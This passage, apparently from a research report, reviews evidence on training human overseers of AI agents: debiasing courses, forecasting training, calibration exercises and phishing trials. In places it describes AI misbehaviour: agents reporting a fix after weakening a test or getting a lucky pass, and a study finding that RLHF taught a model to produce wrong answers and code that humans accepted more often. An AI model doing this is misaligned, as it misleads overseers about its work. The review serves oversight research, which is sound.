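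The common elements theory implies that old practice will help to the extent that new faults resemble old ones. Some faults will be the same whichever model is used. A test that was never run leaves a gap in the log, and a refund that fails to reduce a bill is always an error. Practice in checking such things should stay useful for longer than practice in recognising the style of a particular model's false claims. Practice in recognising style could even do harm if the next model's false claims are worded differently and reviewers are reassured by the absence of the old signs.

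Training can't include planted examples of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. But Kahneman and Klein count noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern as a sign of real expertise, and describe doctors who notice this and then search deliberately for the true diagnosis. An employer could test reviewers for the same ability by leaving a few types of planted fault out of all training and introducing them later without warning. If reviewers caught 60% of the familiar types and 30% of the new ones, the employer would have a rough idea of how much of their skill might carry over to the next model.

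## Can people be taught to resist their own biases?

In the coding experiment, people who missed a hidden defect had most often run only a generic check, which the code would probably pass with or without the defect. Some may not have thought of a better check, but the choice also resembles *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs and to interpret evidence in their favour. Debiasing courses try to change such habits, so they are closer to an overseer's work than meditation or memory games are.

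Overseers could be prone to several other biases. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one considers. Someone who reads an agent's estimate of a family's savings before working out the sum may settle on a figure too close to the agent's. University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) uses home repairs as an example of overconfidence. People expect a job to take a weekend because nobody keeps a record of how often they were wrong. People also infer causes from correlation. Suppose a software test fails at random one time in five. An agent edits the code, the test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the problem, even though the test had an 80% chance of passing without the edit.

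### How debiasing courses work

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four ways to train people out of a bias. A teacher can warn them about it, explain which way it pushes their judgement, give them feedback, or coach them at length. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes a video game that combines all four. Players search for a missing neighbour whose employer has committed fraud, and make decisions that can bring out their biases. After each level, experts explain the biases and suggest ways to avoid them. Players then get feedback on their own decisions and work through practice problems.

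In part of the game, players test rules of the form "if P, then Q". Most people look for cases with both P and Q, but a case of P without Q is more informative. For the billing code in the coding experiment, the rule might be "if there is a refund, the balance falls", and the overseer should look for a refund that leaves the balance unchanged. In another exercise, a cook makes three substitutions in a cake recipe, including honey for sugar, and the cake turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, players learn to put the sugar back and keep the other two substitutions.

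A simpler method, "consider the opposite", asks people to think of reasons their first judgement could be wrong. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) note that this has reduced various biases, whereas just teaching people that biases exist has not been enough.

### The average gain is small

The effect of 0.26 in the earlier worked example comes from the largest synthesis of this research, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025). The review found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and calculated the average from the 41 with suitable results. The 95% interval is 0.14 to 0.39. In that example, where an untrained overseer catches 26% of faults, a trained one would catch between 28% and 33%.

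The true average could be lower, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias (here meaning flaws in a study's design or reporting) and some trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Swaryandini and colleagues also leave open whether students apply what they learn to decisions outside the classroom.

Some biases seemed easier to shift than others. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the review, reports that confirmation bias proved "almost impossible to budge", while overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. It also reports that games worked better than lectures, and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one. These comparisons are tentative, since the review calls for more research on which teaching methods work best. Feedback also doesn't always correct overconfidence quickly, and it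 made no measurable difference in the coding experiment.

### Larger gains from a single game or video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports much larger improvements, including in confirmation bias. An American intelligence research agency funded its two experiments. In each, the researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a game for about an hour or watch a video for about half an hour. One experiment covered confirmation bias and two biases in how people see themselves and others. The other covered anchoring and two other biases, with a new game and video.

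| Training | Fall in bias scores on the same day | Fall two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game including confirmation bias | 46% | 35% |
| Video including confirmation bias | 19% | 20% |
| Game including anchoring | 32% | 24% |
| Video including anchoring | 26% | 19% |

The later improvements had effect sizes between 0.66 and 1.16. For confirmation bias alone, the effect sizes were 0.58 with the game and 0.26 with the video.

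These effect sizes are based on people's own earlier scores, because neither experiment had an untrained group. In one study that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, some people watched a video unrelated to bias, and they too were less biased when they retook the test eight weeks later. The games in that study reduced bias more, so practice at the test explains only part of the improvement. Morewedge and colleagues also calculated at least some of their effect sizes by dividing the average change by how much the change varied between people, not by the ordinary spread of scores, so those effect sizes are on a different scale from the 0.26 in the synthesis.

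The difference between games and videos is easier to interpret, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. The game reduced bias more than the video in both experiments, although its advantage in the anchoring experiment was no longer clear after three months. Right after the training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising and naming the biases, so this is evidently a different skill from avoiding them. The games also took twice as long as the videos, so the extra time may have contributed as much to their advantage as the practice and feedback did.

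Training can also reduce bias in professionals. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested 118 master's students and 71 people who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, more than half of all such analysts in the country. Both groups had about 40 minutes of training, with a short lecture and a group exercise. Before training, the analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions outside their field. Both groups improved by similar amounts, but after training the analysts still gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions and the students to at least 45%.

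Everyone took both tests on the same day and there was no untrained group, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain would last or how much came from practice. It did find no detectable relationship between how biased people thought they were, compared with other people, and how biased their answers were. An employer therefore can't rely on overseers to say whether they need a course.

### Do people use the training when nobody prompts them?

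People who take a test on bias right after playing a game about it know what the researchers want. Overseers, however, have to remember the lesson weeks later, in the middle of other work. Daniel Kahneman doubted that people could do this. *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) quotes a 2018 interview in which he said that training might teach people to reason when something cues them to, but "the world doesn't provide cues".

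Sellier and colleagues tested this objection in a field experiment. Graduate business students in Paris signed up for sessions of the detective game. During the same weeks, a teacher in one of their regular courses gave them a business case about a racing team. Nobody told them that the game and the case were connected. Each student had to decide whether the team should race on a cold day, when withdrawing would be expensive. One chart showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

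Of the 108 students who took the case before playing the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had already played. The gap is 13.4 points, a relative reduction of 19%. (*Rewiring decision-making* gives 29%, which doesn't match these percentages.) The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points.

The researchers didn't assign students at random, so better decision-makers may have signed up for earlier sessions. Students who had already played scored slightly higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, although playing the game might have caused that. The effect remained after adjusting for this test and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, where 50% of the trained group and 86% of the untrained group chose to race. These checks make selection a less likely explanation, but a randomised trial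 would settle whether it is the right one.

Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that had properly tested whether debiasing lasted at least two weeks. Eleven of them used games or videos, mostly covering the same few biases. Several found benefits after eight to 12 weeks. Only one, the racing study, tested whether people used the training in a realistic setting unlike the one where they had learned it. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

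They consider the racing result marginal. The training changed the choices of about 13 in every 100 students, fewer than the 19% they report, because they misread a relative reduction as a share of students. They also suspect that the students had learned a "trick", looking for disconfirming evidence when somebody hands them a hypothesis, and that their general tendency to favour their own beliefs had not changed.

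This distinction may explain why Swaryandini and colleagues found confirmation bias so hard to change, while the game seemed to reduce it. Changing how people test a stated rule is a much smaller task than changing how they weigh evidence about their politics. The smaller change could still be valuable for overseers. An agent's claim that its code works is a stated hypothesis, so it is very useful for a reviewer to have learned to look reliably for a case that would disprove it.

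### Better judgement or more suspicion?

The right answer in the racing case was to withdraw, so a course that only made students more cautious would have looked like a success. Sellier and colleagues considered this possibility and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but adjusting for confidence didn't remove the effect of training. This is only weak evidence against the caution explanation, because someone can demand more evidence before racing without being any less sure of the final decision. A better test would have included a second case in which racing was safe.

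The students' written reasons don't settle the question either. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.5, compared with 2.1), but not significantly more arguments against it. An overseer who learned the same lesson might be less easily persuaded by an agent's report but no better at finding what was wrong with it.

*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) deals with this problem much better. The study compared 113 university students in a one-semester critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The students read short arguments and rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). Five arguments were flawed and two were sound. In one flawed argument, the conclusion was that a country's new crime law had worked, because crime fell by 3% after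 it passed. The sound version added that crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without such a law.

Sixteen months after the class, 94 of the students answered new questions. The table shows their average ratings. Lower ratings are better for the flawed arguments, and ratings of 4 or higher are good for the sound ones.

| Argument | Trained, before | Trained, end of class | Trained, 16 months later | Other students, 16 months later |
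|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed: treats a correlation as a cause | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Flawed: ignores that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Flawed: counts money already lost | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Flawed: ignores the alternatives | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Flawed: expects luck to even out | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Sound: about a cause | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
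| Sound: about a choice | 5.9 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 6.3 |

Trained students became much harder to convince with bad arguments and only slightly harder to convince with good ones. They mostly got better at telling good arguments from bad (sensitivity, in signal detection terms), and perhaps also became slightly more skeptical of all arguments (a shift in criterion). When the arguments were about causes, trained students eventually rated the sound argument 0.3 points above the flawed one, while the other students rated the flawed one 0.8 points above the sound one.

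Bishop and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.83 and 1.06 for the four biases that improved, based on all three tests, including the one at the end of the class. In the ratings after 16 months alone, the gaps ranged from 0.6 (extreme results) to 1.5 (ignored alternatives), so the lasting effects were still large on most of the biases. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, such as the belief that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. Most students already avoided it before the class, which left little room to improve.

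These are the most impressive results in debiasing research, but there are reasons for caution. Students chose their own classes, and those who chose critical thinking may have been keener to learn from it. The two groups had similar scores at the start, though, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Only 28 trained students answered the final questions, which included just one per bias. One of the researchers taught the class, and according to Florida State University (2026), Bishop had spent several years developing it, so another teacher might not get the same results.

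The final test also looked like the earlier ones, with a statement of facts followed by a conclusion. A former student could recognise the format and remember what to do, which is the kind of cue that Kahneman thought the world lacks. The study therefore shows that people can retain a rule for more than a year, but not that they apply it unprompted when an agent tells them it has fixed a test.

### What the successful courses had in common

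The courses with the largest gains taught simple rules. "Ignore money you can't recover" is easy to remember and requires no calculation. Bishop's class began with cases where almost everybody already follows the rule. In one, a person opens one of three envelopes, finds five dollars and takes it without looking in the other two. Students agreed that this was foolish and committed to comparing alternatives. For the rest of the semester, the teacher gave them harder cases on many subjects, mixing the rules so that students had to work out which one applied. When they slipped, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

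This practice in recognising when a rule applies may be the most important part. People can reject a weak causal argument about chocolate and acne, then accept the same argument about capital punishment because it supports their politics. They know the rule but don't notice that it applies. The detective game taught the same lesson through varied problems, and its players improved on types of confirmation-bias question that the game hadn't covered.

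More practice also seems to help. In the review by Korteling and colleagues, three of the four studies with repeated sessions found that playing a game twice reduced bias more than playing it once. Another study trained people to spot similarities between situations that invite the same bias. Four weeks later, they had improved on a combined score for four statistical biases, but not significantly on any one of them.

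The evidence for these ingredients is mostly indirect. Bishop's class combined simple rules, varied cases, months of practice, public commitment and grades, so nobody knows which of them were necessary. Short courses can also have some effect. *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention* (Stoycheff, Baruh and Cemalcılar, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,038 people, in which brief videos reduced biased decisions by 0.51 among teachers and 0.11 among students. Only the teachers also did better on unrelated tasks. However, the videos worked partly by revealing extra information about the situation, so some people may have changed their answers because they learned new facts.

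### Which of an overseer's errors could a rule prevent?

Bishop and colleagues aimed their class at biases that come from poor rules of reasoning, and set aside those that come from stereotypes or work like optical illusions. Some of overseers' errors come from poor reasoning rules too. A developer who believes an agent fixed a randomly failing test has treated a correlation as a cause. Another might rewrite the agent's instructions after its worst day and credit them when it does better, forgetting that very bad days are usually followed by ordinary ones.

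The most useful rule for checking code is probably to ask, before accepting it, what input would make it fail. In the coding experiment, people who ran only the compulsory tests or a generic check accounted for 29 of the 43 missed defects. If the question had led to a repair in a third of those cases, participants would have fixed about 38 of the 71 defects, or 54%, up from 39%. The one-third is a guess, but an employer could test it cheaply. The employer could also put the question on the form that reviewers fill in for every piece of work, which would give them a cue they don't get in daily life.

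A rule can only prompt people to use knowledge they already have. The educational psychologist John Sweller, quoted by EducationHQ, goes further, arguing that no teaching strategy has been shown to produce critical thinking, because people think critically about a subject only when they know a lot about it. Bishop's students improved on arguments about crime, sport and business without studying those subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Sweller's claim. But those arguments contained everything the students needed to see the flaw. An overseer checking the function that merges gym classes has to realise that one class may start at the moment another ends, and no general rule of reasoning supplies that fact.

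Debiasing also can't do much about lapses of attention, or about deception that leaves no usable cue. It may not stop overseers from approving too much when faults are rare, because that can be a rational response to what the employer rewards rather than a bias.

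## Do structured reasoning methods make forecasts and analysis more accurate?

Forecasting is a good way to test structured reasoning methods, which give people a procedure for reaching a judgement, such as first asking how often similar things have happened. Forecasts are scored against events, so trained people can't raise their score by guessing what the researcher wants, as they might on a test of bias, where the researcher chose the answer in advance. Overseers also make forecasts, though they rarely put a number on them. For example, a reviewer who approves code is predicting that it won't fail in use.

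### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each possible outcome, take the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and add up the squares. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores:

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. (Some researchers count only one of the two squares, which halves every score.)

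A good score depends partly on *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will happen. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose one in ten pieces of an agent's work is faulty. A reviewer who gives every piece a 10% chance of being faulty is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone find the faulty pieces. A second reviewer says 50% for one piece in six and 2% for the rest, and faults turn up at those rates. The first reviewer's average Brier score is 0.18 and the second's is 0.12. Both are calibrated, but the second has better *resolution*, meaning that they give different forecasts to cases that turn out differently. Resolution is close to sensitivity in signal detection theory.

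### An hour of training

The best-known test of a reasoning method was part of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Its volunteers estimated the probability of events, such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and could revise their estimates as news came in. The project randomly assigned new volunteers to a training module or to no training, and those who returned the next year stayed in the same group.

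The module took less than an hour. Its later version used the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six letters covered reasoning: use comparison classes (sets of similar past cases), hunt for the right information, adjust forecasts when the evidence changes, use mathematical models, do post-mortems on past forecasts, and select how much effort each question deserves. The last four covered politics: know who holds power, consider the norms of international institutions, look for other perspectives, and allow for wildcards. To use a comparison class, someone forecasting whether a president will lose office within six months would first find out how often presidents lose office in that span, then adjust for what is unusual about this one.

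In its first year, the project tested two modules, one on probability and one on building scenarios. The scenario module resembled the training intelligence analysts already received. The effect sizes in this table are rough calculations from the project's published statistics.

| Year | Trained people | Untrained people | Improvement in Brier score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability module | 119 | 152 | 10% | 0.5 |
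| 1, scenario module | 113 | 152 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% | 0.3 |

A 10% improvement is a small change. It would lower the score of 0.18 in the example above to 0.162, the score of someone who said 71.5% instead of 70%. But the effect sizes are at least as large as the average of 0.26 for debiasing courses. Much of everyone's error comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, so forecasters' average scores are close together, and a slight improvement moves a forecaster ahead of many others. If a course improved fault-finding as much, the overseer in the earlier worked example would catch 31% to 37% of faults instead of 26%.

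The project's trained participants also reported which principles they had used to explain each forecast. In an analysis of all ten principles, only the use of comparison classes was associated with better accuracy, and the political principles were not. People who mentioned post-mortems did worse, probably because people hold post-mortems after a bad forecast. This evidence is correlational, but comparison classes would be easy to use in oversight. For example, before believing an agent's report that all tests pass, a reviewer could check how often such reports from that agent have been false.

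### Did trained people just try harder?

AI Impacts, a research group that summarised the tournament, raises the worry that training only made people take the task more seriously. The untrained group got no alternative course, so this remains possible. In the first year, trained people did revise their forecasts more often on each question, and people who revised more were more accurate. The project's estimates imply that these extra revisions account for about a sixth of the accuracy gain that year and about a quarter in the third year. The project found no clear effect of this kind in the other two years.

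Trained people made no more forecasts in total than untrained people and reported spending about as long on the task (3.7 hours a week versus 4.1). Effort therefore seems to explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it. However, people can concentrate harder without spending longer, and only an active control group would show how much that mattered.

Dropout is another weakness, because the analysis covered only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If less motivated forecasters were more likely to quit in one group than in the other, the people who remained in each group would no longer be comparable.

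Volunteers who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. The project reports a benefit from what it calls targeted practice, but it measured practice by the number of forecasts a person made per question. Someone who keeps revising a forecast is using more recent news than someone who doesn't, and will score better even if they have learned nothing about forecasting.

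### Talent, teams and arithmetic

Training was a small part of the project's success. AI Impacts reports that the project's official forecasts beat those of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, a benefit roughly twice that of the training module.

Some of the rest was arithmetic. The project averaged its volunteers' forecasts and then *extremised* them, which means moving the average away from 50%. The reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If several people have different grounds for thinking an event 70% likely, somebody who knew all those grounds would be more confident than any of them. One formula for this is:

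adjusted forecast = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

The adjustment raises an average forecast of 70% to 84.5%. If events with that average forecast actually happen 84.5% of the time, the adjustment lowers the expected Brier score from 0.30 to 0.26, or by 14%. That is a larger reduction than an hour of training achieved, though the adjustment doesn't improve anyone's judgement.

Each year the project also identified the top 2% of its forecasters, called them *superforecasters*, and put them on teams together the next year. About 70% kept that status from one year to the next, so their success wasn't just luck.

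By a rough calculation, selection explains about two-thirds of the superforecasters' lead in the second year, and their elite teams may explain much of the rest. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean in the year they are chosen. Some of that is luck, so they should average about 1.6 the following year, and only 27% of them should still be in the top 2%. For 70% to stay there, their average would have to be about 2.5. However, real scores may not follow a bell curve this far from the average.

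Selection doesn't pick out only inborn talent, since some of the people selected had taken the training or worked unusually hard. It also yields few people. An employer with 1,000 reviewers could choose 20 who are about 1.6 standard deviations better than average, or train all 1,000 and improve each by 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. Choosing the 20 does more for accuracy, but only training helps when there is more work than 20 people can review.

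The tournament provides little evidence on whether there is a limit to how much training can improve forecasts. In the first year there was some sign that the best trained forecasters had reached a limit, but the pattern did not recur. The project's researchers wrote that training could achieve more than CHAMPS KNOW had, and suggested testing more advanced courses on superforecasters.

### Calibration exercises

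Overseers are often overconfident, and calibration exercises might correct some of that. In 1980 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had volunteers answer 200 questions per session, state how sure they were of each answer, and study detailed feedback. People who started out badly calibrated improved, almost entirely after the first session. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

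In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, feedback may have failed to improve calibration because it covered only three tasks. That is far too few for anyone to learn that they are right only 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

In 2000 Eric Stone and Ryan Opel compared giving people feedback on their confidence with teaching them about the subject, art history. Feedback improved calibration but not people's ability to tell one case from another. Teaching improved that ability but also made people more overconfident. Overseers would therefore need calibration exercises alongside training in the work itself. With only the training, they might catch more faults but be too confident that they had caught them all.

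### Competing hypotheses and argument maps

Intelligence agencies teach a set of procedures called structured analytic techniques. The best known is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

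In the earlier example, a software test passes after an agent edits the code. The agent may have fixed the fault, the test may fail at random, or the agent may have weakened the test. The passing test fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help an overseer choose between them. A log with no changes to the test file is strong evidence that the agent didn't weaken the test. The grid should make this difference obvious to someone who would otherwise have taken the passing test as proof of a repair.

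The method did poorly in its most direct trial. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with others from the same intake who hadn't. The analysts estimated the probabilities of several hypotheses from a set of clues. Those who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate, possibly because the method asks people to count evidence against a hypothesis, which discards information about how strong each item is.

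Statistical adjustments improved the accuracy of these analysts' answers much more than the procedure did. Many had given probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. When the researchers corrected this and then averaged the analysts' answers, the error fell by 61%.

*Argument mapping* has better results on tests of reasoning. Students draw an argument as a diagram, with the conclusion at the top and each reason or objection linked to the claim it supports or disputes. In 2018 Simon Cullen, Adam Elga and colleagues reported on a semester-long Princeton seminar in which students mapped arguments from philosophy texts. The students improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Those questions differ a lot from the seminar exercises, so the students had not simply practised for the test.

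But the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, and the comparison group took no equally demanding course. The seminar also involved months of practice with feedback, like the critical thinking class that Bishop and colleagues studied, so the diagrams may have contributed little. Mapping might help an overseer see that an agent's conclusion rests on an unsupported step, but it can't help much when every step is present and one is false.

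Rationality workshops have the weakest evidence. The best known are run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches techniques for planning, changing habits and questioning one's own beliefs over several days. In 2015 it published a survey that compared participants' answers before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Participants reported improvements in areas such as well-being and confidence in their abilities. The survey had no control group, participants had chosen and often paid to attend, and most of the measures were self-ratings. The workshops may well be useful, but the survey provides little evidence that they make people's judgements more accurate.

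### The best forecasters against AI

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots. It picks the professionals for their long records of accuracy. According to Metaculus, in spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots worked within the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. The bot team was the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

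The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below translates each average score into a single forecast.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' forecast for an event that happens, if the professionals say 70% |
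|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the last of these as a statistical tie. A gap at least that large would appear more than 90% of the time if the teams were equally good. The best professionals still outperformed the bots when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

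Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that one came third in spring 2026 and that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer round on 20 August. A bot went on to win that round, the first AI to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville, who works with the company behind the third-placed bot, considers such tournaments less stringent than a head-to-head contest.

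The comparison is less direct on ForecastBench, a benchmark that includes forecasts by superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by about a year of AI progress and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. But the human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

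Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has caught up with them. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that an AI system relying on market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does, and reports that AI hasn't matched its forecasters in work for clients. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion and acknowledges that its sample is small. It also cites the large lead that Metaculus's professional forecasters once had over AI, which has since disappeared.

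### Oversight after the tie

AI has now matched forecasters who had been selected for skill and had long practice, teammates, and feedback from how events turned out. More training is unlikely to restore their lead for long. The improvement from 70% to 71.5% would add about 2 points on Metaculus's scale, while the bot team gained almost 20 points between spring 2025 and summer 2026. Unaided people may forecast less well than this tie suggests, because de Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis.

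People could still be useful overseers of a system that forecasts as well as they do, provided they make different mistakes from it. Knowing when to overrule it is difficult, though, and Shi and colleagues found no rule for combining people and models that worked better than relying on the better of the two. Forecasts are easier to combine, because anyone can average a human probability with an AI one without deciding who is right. The Metaculus results do not show whether a team of people and AI would forecast better than either alone.

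An employer can also check an AI forecaster without being able to outdo it, by comparing its forecasts with what happens. This takes many forecasts, because a single forecast of 70% isn't proved wrong if the event doesn't happen. Judging by the spread of results in spring 2026, it would take roughly 550 questions to detect reliably that a system had become worse by 2 points, the gain from an hour of training. The record would also cover only questions whose answers are known, so a system could be accurate on all of those and still be misleading about events that are decades away.

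The same scores are available to AI developers, who can train and select systems on thousands of questions whose answers are already known. The tasks where people learn best, those with quick, clear feedback, may therefore also be the ones where AI overtakes them first. Much of oversight lacks such feedback. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that AI's success on ordinary questions doesn't establish how well it handles conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An overseer deciding whether to stop an agent faces a conditional question too, because they have to predict what the agent will do if it carries on. If they stop it, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

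## Does training protect people against deception and over-trust in machines?

Overseeing differs from forecasting because the work an overseer checks may have been shaped to pass the check. A scammer can rewrite an email until enough people click on it. An AI system can learn to make convincing errors without anyone intending it, because developers train models partly by having people rate answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This rewards correct answers, but also wrong answers that look correct.

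In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested how training a model on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects people's ability to judge its answers. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer from a model, before or after RLHF. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people wrote for them.

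An AI system's own training may remove the signs of error that a course teaches people to recognise. Nobody seems to have tested whether a course can keep up with these changes. The closest large experiments are on phishing, in which scammers send emails to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password.

### Eight months of fake phishing emails

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial of such training, with 19,789 employees of the hospital system UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months, from a set of ten. The hospital system randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a static or interactive training page. In the fifth, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

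On average across the ten emails, about 14% of untrained staff and 12% of trained staff clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The table shows six of the emails.

| Subject of the email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
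| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. A scammer who switched from the password email to the vacation email would gain 29 points, about 17 times the reduction from training.

In the earlier worked example, an equivalent improvement would raise an overseer's detection rate from 26% to about 29%. Even this assumes the trained staff became better at recognising phishing, and not just warier of all email. We can't tell which happened from clicks on fake phishing emails alone.

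The effect was small partly because people paid little attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. The training pages also reached only staff who clicked, typically about a tenth in a given month, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because staff who had just completed a required annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

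Interactive training looked more promising. People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had started one without finishing. More careful people may have been more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished the static pages did no better than those who didn't. However, finishing an interactive page required answering every question, and fewer people did it, so it may have selected more strongly for careful people.

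### Lessons or reminders?

Two studies from ETH Zurich suggest that phishing training works mainly as a reminder, when it works at all. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half were sent to a voluntary training page whenever they fell for a fake email. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, and the other half took 2,155. The page may have given people a false sense of security. Of those who remembered seeing it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack.

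Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, compared the effect of teaching people about phishing with the effect of reminding them about it. They sent three fake phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some people who fell for one saw a training page, while others got an email the next day warning that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. A control group got neither. Among people who had already failed a test, 7.9% of the control group went on to fall for all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got only the warning. These are ten people, one person and two people, so the sizes of the effects are very uncertain. But a warning that taught nothing about phishing seemed to work about as well as a lesson. Lain and colleagues conclude that people fall for phishing mostly because they aren't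 paying attention, not because they don't know what to look for.

If the same is true of overseers, planted faults might help even when nobody explains the answers, but the employer would have to keep planting them. Six weeks is too short to show how quickly a reminder wears off.

Technical measures did more than training. In the 2021 study, people took 2,994 dangerous actions when emails carried no warning and 998 when a short banner marked them as suspicious. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the hospital researchers recommend password managers that work only on the correct website. These check the web address, so a persuasive email doesn't affect them.

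### Why other results look so much better

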